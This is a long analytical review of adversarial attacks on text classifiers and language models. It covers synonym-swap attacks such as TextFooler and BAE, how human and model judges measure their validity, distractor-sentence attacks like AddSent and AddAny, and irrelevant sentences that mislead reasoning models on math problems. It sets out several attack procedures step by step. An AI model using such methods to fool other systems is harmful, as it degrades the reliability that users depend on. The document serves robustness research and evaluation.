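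After each swap, TextFooler's sentence-similarity check compared the new text with the version just before that swap, not with the original, so many small changes could add up to a large one. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, changed the check to compare with the original and kept the same thresholds. The attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news stories and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. Removing the check altogether raised the rate only to 88.8% and 91.4%, so the original check had barely limited the attack.

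### Is BERT robust after all?

Hauser and colleagues estimate that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks by TextFooler and three similar programs fail to preserve meaning. They conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attacks suggest, which is a stronger conclusion than Morris and colleagues draw.

In one study, raters judged single word swaps instead of whole texts. For each attack, ten people rated each of 100 swaps, shown in an eleven-word passage, on a scale from 1 to 7 for how much they agreed that the swap preserved the meaning. The mean was 3.47 for TextFooler, 2.70 for PWWS (which takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet), 2.55 for BERT-Attack and 1.85 for BAE. BERT-Attack and BAE use BERT to predict which words would fit in the gap. This tends to produce fluent sentences, but words with opposite meanings often fit the same gap. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps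 and 3% of BAE's scored above 5, the rating for "somewhat agree".

An attack usually makes several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every swap is. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that make i swaps, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

p(1)·q + p(2)·q² + p(3)·q³ + …

If each swap independently has a 24% chance (q) of being valid, an attack with two swaps has a 5.8% chance of being valid and one with three swaps has a 1.4% chance. Over all attacks, the estimated share that are valid is about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE.

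The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues admit that they are not, but argue that the estimate is if anything too high, because the last swap in an attack tends to be milder than the others and because readers are less likely to accept a text with many changes. But the estimate could instead be too low, because some texts are probably easier to alter well than others. If every swap were good in 24% of texts and bad in the rest, the share of good swaps would still be 24%, but 24% of attacks would also be valid, however many swaps each one made. The real figure probably lies between the formula's estimate and 24%, and only ratings of whole texts could determine it.

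Even if the 4% is correct, it does not show how often BERT was right, because it concerns meaning rather than labels. The 11.7% that Zhou and colleagues reported for BAE does not show this either.

The words that the attacks choose are better evidence for Hauser and colleagues' conclusion. In the news stories, the typical word that TextFooler removed had appeared 736 times in BERT's training examples for the task, and the typical replacement 18 times. Part of the weakness may therefore be unfamiliar vocabulary. When they added randomly chosen neighbouring words to the training texts, TextFooler's success rate fell from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp reviews, but it was still 52.4% on news stories. When they also had the model classify eight randomly reworded versions of each text and combine the results, both rates fell below 5%. However, they did not test an attacker who could query this whole system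 and adapt to it.

They also tried thresholds between TextFooler's and those of Morris and colleagues. With thresholds of 0.7 for words and 0.90 for sentences, and no extra training, the attack succeeded on 11.6% of news stories and 25.2% of Yelp reviews. The Yelp classifier is more robust than the headline figures implied, but calling it robust seems too strong when a few fairly close substitutions make it fail on a quarter of reviews.

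### Too few swaps to choose from

Strict thresholds exclude bad swaps but may also exclude good ones. Morris and colleagues publish ten randomly chosen attacks on film reviews, of which nine succeeded with the original settings and one with the strict settings. One of the eight attacks that no longer succeeded had changed "this could be a passable date film" to "this could be a presentable date film". Many readers would accept that as the same lukewarm verdict, and BERT changed its prediction from negative to positive. The one attack that succeeded with the strict settings replaced "some clever bits" with "some clever traits", which is arguably a worse swap. Hauser and colleagues likewise object that thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98 exclude the lower-scoring swaps that their raters had accepted.

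*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) explains why no threshold on word vectors works well. Word vectors ignore context, so they cannot rule out a synonym for the wrong sense, such as "competition" for "race" in the earlier example. Chiang and Lee measured how well cosine similarity separates synonyms for the right sense from other words. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Cosine similarity scored 0.980 against antonyms, as expected from vectors built to separate them, but only 0.627 against synonyms for the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", it scored 0.433. Those forms tend to be closer to the original word than true synonyms are, so raising the threshold removes synonyms and keeps changes of word ending.

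This fits one of the strict attack's successes, in which BERT changed its prediction from negative to positive when "Skip the film" became "Skip the films". The model is clearly wrong, and the example is valid under most definitions, but it tests a narrower change than a synonym swap.

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that with a word threshold of 0.9, the average word in the vector collection has 0.72 permitted replacements, and many words have none. If each of W words has T replacements, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 possible altered texts. Ten words with 50 replacements each give more than 10¹⁷ possibilities, while ten words with an average of 0.72 give at most 225. The other checks reduce this further.

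With so few possibilities, a weak search is unlikely to explain a low success rate. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared ten search methods on short film reviews under the same constraints. With a word-vector threshold of 0.9, their success rates ranged from 17.0% to 21.8%. These figures are higher than the 10.6% above because the study used a different check on whole sentences. When the replacements came from WordNet instead, with no such threshold, the rates were 53.4% to 65.8%, and with another dictionary database they were 48.8% to 82.4%. Changing the permitted words usually made more difference than changing the search. Berger and colleagues came close to the best methods with a program that kept trying random permitted words, which succeeded 17.3% of the time on the same kind of reviews.

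The low rate doesn't show that the model is robust either. Berger and colleagues call the models "very brittle" because a word with any permitted replacements has only two or three on average, all very close to the original, and one of these is often enough to change the prediction. A model that errs on a tenth of reviews when the attacker has so few options might err on many more if the attacker could use every wording that people accept as equivalent. None of these studies measured how often BERT fails on the full range of valid synonym swaps, and that rate can't be taken from the looser experiments because many of their successful attacks changed the text's meaning.

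### The same thresholds on newer models

BERT dates from 2018, so these results no longer describe current language models. The method of checking meaning has changed less. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) describes word-level attacks on models including Meta's large language model Llama 3, and still uses the cosine similarity of sentence vectors to measure how well meaning is preserved. *destroR* (2025), which presents attacks on models for Bangla, also requires a minimum similarity score, but warns that the score can be too high for very short texts and that people have not yet checked the results.

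Automatic measures can miss changes in meaning that human judges catch. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, extended a word-swap attack on programs that detect misinformation. On a fact-checking task, it fooled the strongest classifier almost every time, and the altered texts scored 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of preserved meaning. Human judges examined a sample of the attack's output, nearly all of it from that task and classifier, and found that 7% preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Fazla and colleagues blame the use of a language model to suggest words that fit the context, as BAE had done five years earlier, and the option of deleting words. Changing a claim's meaning can easily change whether it is true, so many of these "successes" may have been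 correct predictions.

Synonym swaps can also lower the scores of large language models when no one searches for the most damaging ones. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to replace words with synonyms throughout three sets of test questions, then compared the scores of 23 models on the original and altered versions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 percentage points. Rearranging the sentences without changing the words lowered it by only 1.64 points. Larger models did not reliably lose less accuracy. GPT-5-mini, for example, dropped 9.3 points from a score of 80.0%.

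No attacker selected these swaps, so the fall is in one respect more worrying than an attack success rate. But the paper's own example raises doubt about whether the swaps preserve meaning. In a question about Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs", the altered version gives the correct answer as "Ladder of necessities". Another established term, "Expectancy-value", becomes "Anticipation-benefit". The rewriting model had instructions to leave technical terms alone. A student who knew the subject might well hesitate over the new options, so part of the 7.72-point fall probably reflects questions that the rewriting damaged. On SQuAD, a reading test in which the rewriting model had to leave the answer in the passage untouched, the share of exactly correct answers fell by at most 5.8 points for any model. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tests also differ in other ways.

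*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found that synonym swaps in students' answers harmed the reliability of marking by language models more than typing errors did. In some cases, though, the swap had changed what the answer said, so marking it wrong was correct.

Language models can also check whether a change preserves meaning, in place of a similarity threshold. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) describes using a language model to approve word-level changes to arithmetic and general-knowledge questions. People then checked 50 altered questions from each of three collections and judged that between 88% and 98% had kept their meaning. This is far higher than the 7% for the misinformation attack, but the annotators only had to say whether the meaning differed "substantially", a more lenient question than the one Morris and colleagues recommend. Swapping single words may also be a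 poor way to test current models. According to *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), it produces unnatural questions and succeeds less often than rewording the whole question.

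## Word-swap attacks judged by readers: same label or same meaning?

To find out how often a word-swap attack exposes a real error, researchers can show people the altered text by itself and ask them to label it. This is more direct than asking people to rate meaning, which isn't enough to answer the question. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) gave this test to 378 readers.

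### Nine attacks and 378 readers

The nine attacks, which include TextFooler, BAE and PWWS, all replace words. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran them against versions of DistilBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) that classify film and business reviews as positive or negative, using reviews of at most 50 words. Each participant read ten reviews one at a time, five unaltered and five that an attack had successfully altered, and never saw two versions of the same review. They labelled each review positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw other altered reviews beside the originals and rated whether the meaning was the same, from 1 ("No") to 4 ("Yes").

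An altered review counted as valid if the reader gave it the label recorded in the dataset, so this tests label invariance. Because there were only two labels, a reader who chose the dataset's label disagreed with the classifier's changed prediction.

| Attack | Readers gave the expected label | Readers suspected alteration | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
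| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All altered reviews | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.78% | 21.43% | |

Readers gave the expected label to reviews altered by the top four attacks at rates not significantly different from those for unaltered reviews. For BAE and CLARE, they gave the expected label only slightly more often than they would have by guessing.

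Readers suspected BAE's reviews less often than TextFooler's, although BAE was far worse at keeping the label. They were suspicious mainly of unclear writing, and an attack can reverse a review's verdict while leaving the writing clear. Readers suspected 87% of the altered reviews whose meaning they rated "not clear" and 26% of those they rated "very clear".

### How much of the disagreement the attacks caused

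According to the paper's introduction, the alterations would lead participants to put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But readers also rejected the dataset's label for 11.22% of the unaltered reviews, so the excess is about 17 percentage points. The comparison is fair because the unaltered reviews came from the same pool of successfully attacked reviews. Weak English doesn't explain the excess, since native speakers gave altered reviews the expected label slightly less often (70.7%) than people with limited English (72.4%).

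Seventeen points is a net figure, and it could arise in more than one way. Suppose the attacks reversed the sentiment of a share r of the reviews and left the rest alone. Readers who had disagreed with the dataset about a reversed review would now agree with it, so

0.888(1 − r) + 0.112r = 0.719,

which gives r = 0.22. Suppose instead that the attacks made a share g of the reviews unintelligible, so that readers had to guess. Then

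0.888(1 − g) + 0.5g = 0.719,

and g = 0.44. The same 17 points could mean that 22% of the reviews now said the opposite or that 44% no longer said anything definite, and the truth is probably a mixture.

For BAE and CLARE, readers' labels could be explained by 43% of the altered reviews having their meaning reversed or by 86% being unintelligible. Reversal seems more likely, since readers found these reviews a little clearer than the average altered review. PWWS produced the least clear reviews, yet readers gave 74.8% of them the expected label. BAE and CLARE both take their replacements from a language model, which makes them prone to choosing opposites.

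Altering fewer words would not necessarily make readers more likely to give the expected label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words an attack changed and whether readers gave that label, though readers found heavily altered reviews less clear and more suspicious.

### TextFooler at 86% and at 18%

Zhou and colleagues judged some of the same attacks much more harshly. They require an altered text to keep its meaning, and when human judges applied that test, TextFooler's attack success rate fell from 98.8% to 17.8%, and PWWS's fell from 87.6% to 29.0%. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave the expected label to 85.9% of the reviews altered by TextFooler.

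The two figures for TextFooler have different denominators, but this barely affects the comparison. Zhou and colleagues divide by the number of texts the model had classified correctly, and TextFooler successfully altered 98.8% of those. As a share of altered texts, their figure is 17.8/98.8, or 18.0%, which leaves a gap of 68 points.

The two studies asked readers very different questions. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, five of the six authors did the rating. They saw both versions with the changed words marked and scored the similarity of meaning from 1 to 5. Dyrmishi's readers saw one review and had two options. An example from Zhou and colleagues' paper shows how far the answers can diverge. An attack changed "smart and fun, but far more witty than it is wise" to "smart and funny, but not more funny than it is wise". The altered version got a meaning score of 3 because the comparison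 between wit and wisdom had changed, but most readers would still call the review favourable.

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked both kinds of question about reviews from one pool, so their survey shows roughly what the change of question does by itself. TextFooler's mean score for preserved meaning was 2.47 out of 4. With a mean that low, at most 49% of the ratings can have been a plain "Yes", even if all the others were "No". If validity requires a "Yes", switching from label to meaning removes at least 37 of the 68 points. If "Almost", the rating of 3, is good enough, the share could be as high as 74%, and the switch might remove as few as 12. (The switch also changes the layout, since readers judging meaning see the original too.)

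Much of the remaining gap may come from where the judges set the cutoff between valid and invalid. Zhou and colleagues don't report the minimum score for their human judgments or which dataset the texts came from, but they do report results for a small language model that they trained to give similar scores. On short film reviews, TextFooler's success rate against BERT was 93.9% with no check on meaning and 50.3% with a minimum score of 2 on a five-point scale. Raising the minimum to 3 cut the rate by about two-thirds, to 16.0%.

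This also weakens the evidence that the model can stand in for human judges. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that its scores were within one point of the human scores 99% of the time, but a one-point difference is enough to change the conclusion. Its scores matched the human scores exactly 86% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4.

The choice of dataset probably matters less, at least among reviews. With a minimum score of 3, TextFooler's success rate against BERT was 16.0% to 19.2% on the four sets of reviews that Zhou and colleagues tested, and 5.9% on news stories. The model under attack made more difference, since on the short film reviews the rate was 33.1% against an older kind of neural network, twice the rate against BERT.

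Zhou and colleagues treat a change of meaning as a sign that the label has changed, but this sign was unreliable for sentiment in the survey. Readers gave the expected label to 86.8% of the reviews altered by the Kuleshov attack, even though the mean score for meaning was only 2.09, close to "Somehow". Meaning and label are more tightly linked in fact-checking, since a claim whose meaning changes may no longer be true. All the altered texts that judges rated for Fazla and colleagues came from fact-checking.

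The label is the right test of whether the classifier erred, and by that test most of TextFooler's successes on short reviews were real errors. The 85.9% comes from 192 judgments, so it could well be off by a few points, but it is far above 18%. Hauser and colleagues may be right that nearly all such attacks fail to preserve meaning, but their conclusion that the classifiers are robust doesn't follow. The evidence of real errors is weaker for BAE, because readers agreed with the classifier's new prediction on almost half of its reviews.

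### Four readers out of five

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items for comparing models), by attacking five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. They showed each altered text to five paid workers who had passed a short training test, and kept it only if at least four chose the original label. This rule again tests label invariance, but it also requires the answer to be clear.

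According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the altered texts either changed the original meaning or misled the human annotators. The paper's breakdown doesn't support this, because most of the texts were never shown to a human. Programs first removed texts that failed to fool two other models and texts in which more than 15% of the words had changed. The results for sentences from film reviews, averaged over five word-level attacks, were as follows.

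| Reason for discarding a text | Average share of candidates | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| It did not fool the other models | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| More than 15% of its words had changed | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Fewer than four of five people agreed | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| People agreed on a different label | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| Total | 89.6% | 90.6% |

Workers saw 22% of the candidates and discarded a little over half of those, or about 12% of all candidates, which is a poor result for the attacks. But only 17% of the texts they saw had clearly changed label. More often, the workers couldn't agree.

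Even these shares may not be typical of what the attacks produce, because the first filter probably favours invalid texts. For example, if "best" is changed to "worst" in the sentence that calls a film one of Williams' best, any competent classifier will switch its prediction to negative. The altered sentence will therefore "fool" all three models and pass the first filter. It also passes the second, since only one word in seven (14.3%) has changed. A subtle synonym that exploits a quirk of one model is a better adversarial example but is more likely to be filtered out. The human check is needed partly to remove texts that passed the automatic filters because their correct label had changed.

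After all four filters, TextFooler's success rate on these sentences fell from 95.4% to 9.0%. Most of that fall has nothing to do with human judgment, so the 9.0% is not a stricter version of Zhou and colleagues' 17.8%.

Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, nevertheless repeat the 90% figure to explain why they had people check their Tibetan benchmark. They use a different rule, under which three annotators compare each altered text with its original and give it a single score from 1 to 5 for how well it keeps both the look and the meaning. A text passes only if all three give it at least 4. The annotators don't assign a label, so the rule could reject a text that every reader would classify correctly.

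### When people disagree about the original

All these studies treat the dataset's label as correct, yet people often disagree with it before any attack. Wang and colleagues tested their workers on 100 unaltered film-review sentences. Individual workers matched the dataset's label 89.2% of the time, almost the same rate as Dyrmishi's readers, and a majority vote matched it 95.0% of the time. If the individual disagreements had been careless mistakes spread evenly across the sentences, a majority vote of five workers would have matched the label about 99% of the time. The actual rate was lower, so the disagreements seem to have been concentrated in a few sentences that many people labeled differently from the dataset, though the sample is small.

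Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, argues that such disagreement is often informative and that researchers shouldn't discard it. Some of it is error, but some arises because a case is difficult, the question is subjective, or several answers are plausible. For example, the dataset labels the earlier "passable date film" remark as negative, but a reader who took it as mild praise would not be making a mistake.

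People agree much less about altered texts than about unaltered ones. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.74 for unaltered film-review sentences, 0.26 for altered ones before filtering and 0.52 after filtering. On a task that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the corresponding values were 0.68, 0.11 and 0.44.

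Requiring four votes out of five removes most contested texts. This makes sense for a benchmark, because it is hard to say that a model got the answer wrong if people can't agree on it. But the rule doesn't show whether the attack caused the disagreement. If three out of five people would call a review positive both before and after an attack, the attack hasn't changed how people read it, but the rule still rejects the attacked version. Counting that rejection as a fault in the attack is a mistake similar to the one behind the 28% figure.

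A better test for a single text would compare votes on the altered version with votes from other people on the original. A review that goes from nine positive votes out of ten to six has become less clearly positive, although its majority label is the same. None of the studies above collected such votes for individual pairs of texts. Researchers already have ways to train models on votes like these. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large comparison in which two simple methods, training on the full spread of votes or treating each person's vote as a separate example, did better than more complicated ones.

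Knowing why people disagree would also help. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes collections of sentence pairs for which annotators gave a reason with each label. These reasons could help separate a misreading from a second sensible reading, which matters more for sentence pairs than for film reviews. On one sentence-pair task, the workers hired by Wang and colleagues matched the dataset's labels only 80.4% of the time on unaltered text.

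### A language model as the reader

Human votes are expensive, so some researchers now ask a language model to label the altered texts. Guo and colleagues, whose ten volunteers labelled altered film reviews, also gave GPT-4o a larger set of altered texts that had fooled BERT. Their "consistency rate" is the share of altered texts to which GPT-4o gives the original's label. This rate tests label invariance, as Dyrmishi's test does. Guo and colleagues present it as a measure of preserved meaning, but GPT-4o never compares the two versions. Their "fully understood rate" is the share of altered texts that GPT-4o marks as fully understood, which measures clarity.

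The results for LBA, their own attack, were:

| Texts | Expected label, original | Expected label, altered | Altered text fully understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| News stories | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Business reviews from Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| Long film reviews | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

As with the survey, the useful figure is the difference between the first two columns, which is about 25 points for short film reviews and no more than 4 for the others. Most of LBA's successes on the longer texts therefore seem to be real errors by BERT. On short film reviews, LBA was no better than TextHoaxer, a rival attack that scored 66.1%.

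The last column shows that an altered review can keep its label without being fully understood. GPT-4o gave the expected label to 95% of the altered Yelp reviews but fully understood only a third of them. One of the paper's showcase examples, from an attack on the language model LLaMA 2, is a restaurant review in which "top notch" service became "top buttocks". The review is still obviously positive, so the model was wrong to change its prediction to negative. This makes it a valid adversarial example by the label test, but it would fail any reasonable test of whether the meaning was preserved or whether the text looks suspicious.

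Word swaps can also fool GPT-4o, a weakness that the human readers don't have as judges. When Guo and colleagues attacked it directly, they changed its prediction on 71.7% of the short film reviews it had classified correctly and on 50.7% of the Yelp reviews. Some of those swaps will have changed the correct label, but probably not all. So when GPT-4o rejects the expected label for a text that fooled BERT, the swap may have changed the text's sentiment, or it may have fooled both models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) similarly notes that when a model disagrees with a human label, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text may allow more than one reading, and a simple comparison can't tell these apart. Its remedy is to check whether the texts on which the model disagrees with people are also the ones on which people disagree with each other.

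GPT-4o seems to have been a fairly accurate judge in this case. The volunteers' figures for LBA, 70.4% on short film reviews and 90.6% on long ones, were within about four points of GPT-4o's. However, the volunteers' texts came from a run that allowed the attack more queries to BERT, so the two sets of texts are not identical.

Models can also judge meaning, though people agree less about it. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, two annotators judged whether altered questions still meant the same as the originals. Their agreement with each other was 0.63 on a scale like Fleiss' kappa, and the model judge's agreement with them was 0.68 and 0.64. The model agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other. With this much disagreement between the annotators, closer agreement with either one would not prove that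 the model was a better judge.

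## Distractor sentences: the text says more, but the answer stays the same

Swapping words can change the correct label because it replaces something the writer said. An attacker can instead keep the whole text and add a sentence. Jia and Liang (2017) did this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, using SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer to each question is a string of words in its paragraph, so the correct label is that answer rather than a class.

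Jia and Liang set two requirements for an altered item. A person must still judge the recorded answer to be correct, and the item must be "close" to the original. They give no measure of closeness, but their method provides a kind of it. For a paragraph p, a question q and an answer a, the attack turns

(p, q, a) into (p + s, q, a),

where s is a new sentence at the end of the paragraph. The original text survives whole, and the altered item is valid as long as s does not contradict the answer.

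Adding a distractor sentence gives up meaning preservation, because the longer paragraph makes a claim that the original did not. Jia and Liang considered paraphrasing instead, but thought it too hard to automate reliably because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Their examples have to meet only label invariance, one of the four requirements that a small pixel change meets at once.

### How AddSent turns a question into a distractor

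Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, generates a sentence that looks like an answer to the question but is about something else. They illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes what the question is about. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with words that have similar vectors. The result is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
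2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, using a list of 26 types. Here it picks "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five paid workers each correct the English, and three others discard versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the real answer. AddSent tries each remaining version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

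The first step makes the example valid. A sentence about NBC's foreign business doesn't answer a question about ABC's domestic business, even if the two share many words. Word vectors place related names close together. This is a problem for synonym attacks, but it is useful here because the program is trying to change the meaning.

A simpler version, AddOneSent, adds one of the approved sentences at random and never consults the model.

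Unlike AddSent, AddAny doesn't require the added text to be a sentence. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them repeatedly, trying 20 other common words and every word of the question in each position. It keeps whichever word most reduces the model's expected score, which it can calculate only with access to the model's probabilities for each answer. The result is usually gibberish containing many of the question's words. Readers wouldn't mistake it for part of a Wikipedia article, but gibberish can't contradict the correct answer, so AddAny is at least as safe as AddSent by the label test.

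### Sixteen models and their human readers

SQuAD gives partial credit for an answer through the F1 score. If P is the share of the predicted words that belong to the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model found, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For example, if the correct answer is "John Elway", the answer "Elway" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

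AddSent reduced the average F1 score of sixteen models from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang tried AddAny on only four of the models, and it reduced the average for those four to 6.7. All sixteen were small networks from before BERT, so the figures are now of historical interest.

People also did worse on the altered paragraphs. Their F1 score fell from 92.6 to 79.5 with AddSent, but that drop overstates how much the added sentences confused them. AddSent uses the worst result from up to five versions of an item, and if five groups of people answered the same unaltered question, one group might well get it wrong. With AddOneSent, which adds a single randomly chosen distractor, the human score was 89.2. The models averaged 46.6 with AddOneSent, so the fairest comparison is a loss of about 29 points for the models and 3.4 for people.

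Jia and Liang also read 100 of the AddSent items that had fooled one of the models. The new sentence could be taken as answering the question in only one of them, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic" and so hadn't changed the subject. This error rate is far lower than those of the word-swap attacks, although the workers had already removed the sentences they thought contradicted the answer. Some of the other new sentences were odd, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." A reader would suspect tampering but would still answer the question correctly.

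Training on distractors helped one model very little once the distractors changed. Its score on AddSent items rose from 34.8 to 70.4 after it trained on similar items. But when Jia and Liang put the distractor at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, only slightly better than the 34.3 it scored without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

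### Fickle or obstinate?

In the four-way table of labels and predictions, these are fickle adversarial examples, since the correct answer stays the same and the model's answer changes. Yet Jia and Liang describe the problem in a way that sounds more like the obstinate kind. They say that image classifiers are oversensitive to changes that don't matter, while the models they test suffer from "overstability", a failure to respond to changes that do.

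Both descriptions are right, because they compare the distractor with different texts. Suppose the question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the paragraph shows that the answer is Prague. An attack then adds "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", and the model now answers "Chicago".

| Texts compared | Correct answer | Model's answer | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paragraph without and with the sentence about Tadakatsu | Prague for both | Prague, then Chicago | Fickle |
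| "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and the sentence about Tadakatsu, each on its own | Chicago, then no answer | Chicago for both | Obstinate |

The experiment measured the change in the first row. The second row illustrates Jia and Liang's explanation for it, that the model responds to the sentence about Tadakatsu as if it were about Tesla. They did not run the second comparison, which would require a model that can decline to answer. The version of SQuAD they used did not call for such a model, because every question had an answer in its paragraph. "Fickle" and "obstinate" therefore describe a pair of texts, while "overstability" is a claim about the cause. The same altered text can be fickle compared with one text and obstinate compared with another.

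With AddSent, the evidence for that cause is fairly good. When models answered wrongly, they took the answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. One model was also fooled less often on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the cases in which it kept its correct answer, but only 11.8% of those in which it switched to a wrong one. We would expect this from a model that matches words, because changing one word of a short question leaves few words for the distractor to share with it.

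AddAny fits the diagnosis less well. A variant that used only common words, without deliberately including any from the question, still reduced the four models' average score to 46.1. A string of common words hardly resembles an answer, so this looks more like oversensitivity to noise. The gibberish was also much less effective against models it wasn't built for. Word strings that reduced one model's score to 7.6 left the other three between 54 and 61, whereas AddSent's sentences transferred well between models.

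The remedy depends on the cause. Training a model to ignore small changes of wording might fix oversensitivity, but it could make overstability worse, since the model has to distinguish "Tesla" from "Tadakatsu".

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Researchers now test large language models with distractor sentences too, often in school mathematics problems. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) describes two early collections of such problems, GSM-IC from 2023 and GSM-Plus from 2024. Both added irrelevant sentences to the problems, which lowered the models' accuracy.

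The best-known example is a word problem from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024). Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but two models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Adding such irrelevant remarks lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by more than 65% for one small model. Showing the models eight solved problems with similar remarks did not help either of the two models for which the paper describes the result. *GSM-Symbolic* concludes that the models may be matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

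The sentence about kiwis belongs to one problem, but Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that an attacker could add to any problem. To save money, they searched on DeepSeek V3, which is cheaper than the reasoning models they wanted to attack. GPT-4o revised each question up to 20 times, stopping when DeepSeek V3 got it wrong. This worked for 574 of 1,618 questions, and 114 of those also misled DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step.

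People then checked the apparently successful attacks on R1. Only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning, even though GPT-4o had been instructed to keep them mathematically unchanged and had criticised its own revisions before submitting them. R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of the problems that kept their meaning, so only about half of the apparent successes (0.6 × 0.8 = 48%) were valid adversarial examples.

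From the valid ones, Rajeev and colleagues took three sentences and added each to 225 new problems. They report how many times more often the model erred than without the sentence:

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model trained on R1's output |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.0 | 1.24 |
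| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

According to the paper's abstract, the fact about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The results in the table don't support this, since the fact made no difference to R1 and raised the other model's error rate by about a quarter.

The threefold increase in the last row is also less impressive than it looks. It counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error, which gives the model three chances to go wrong. R1's error rate without any added sentence was 1.5%. If that is the rate for a single attempt, three attempts with no distractor at all would produce at least one error on up to

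1 − (1 − 0.015)³ = 4.4%

of problems, almost the same as the 4.5% that Rajeev and colleagues report with the distractors. The figure would be lower if R1 tends to fail on the same hard problems each time, so the sentences may still have had some effect. The individual rows are better evidence, but even a doubling from 1.5% means only about seven errors in 225 problems instead of three or four.

The distractor sentences also made the models write more. R1's responses more than doubled in length on 16.2% of problems, and OpenAI o1's did on 9.9%. A long response with the right answer isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, but it raises the cost of running the model.

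### Could a reader reasonably use the extra sentence?

Adding a sentence is more likely to change the answer to a mathematics problem than the answer to a question about a Wikipedia paragraph. The solver is supposed to work from the conditions in the text, and a new sentence may be a new condition. People also normally expect a writer to mention things for a reason.

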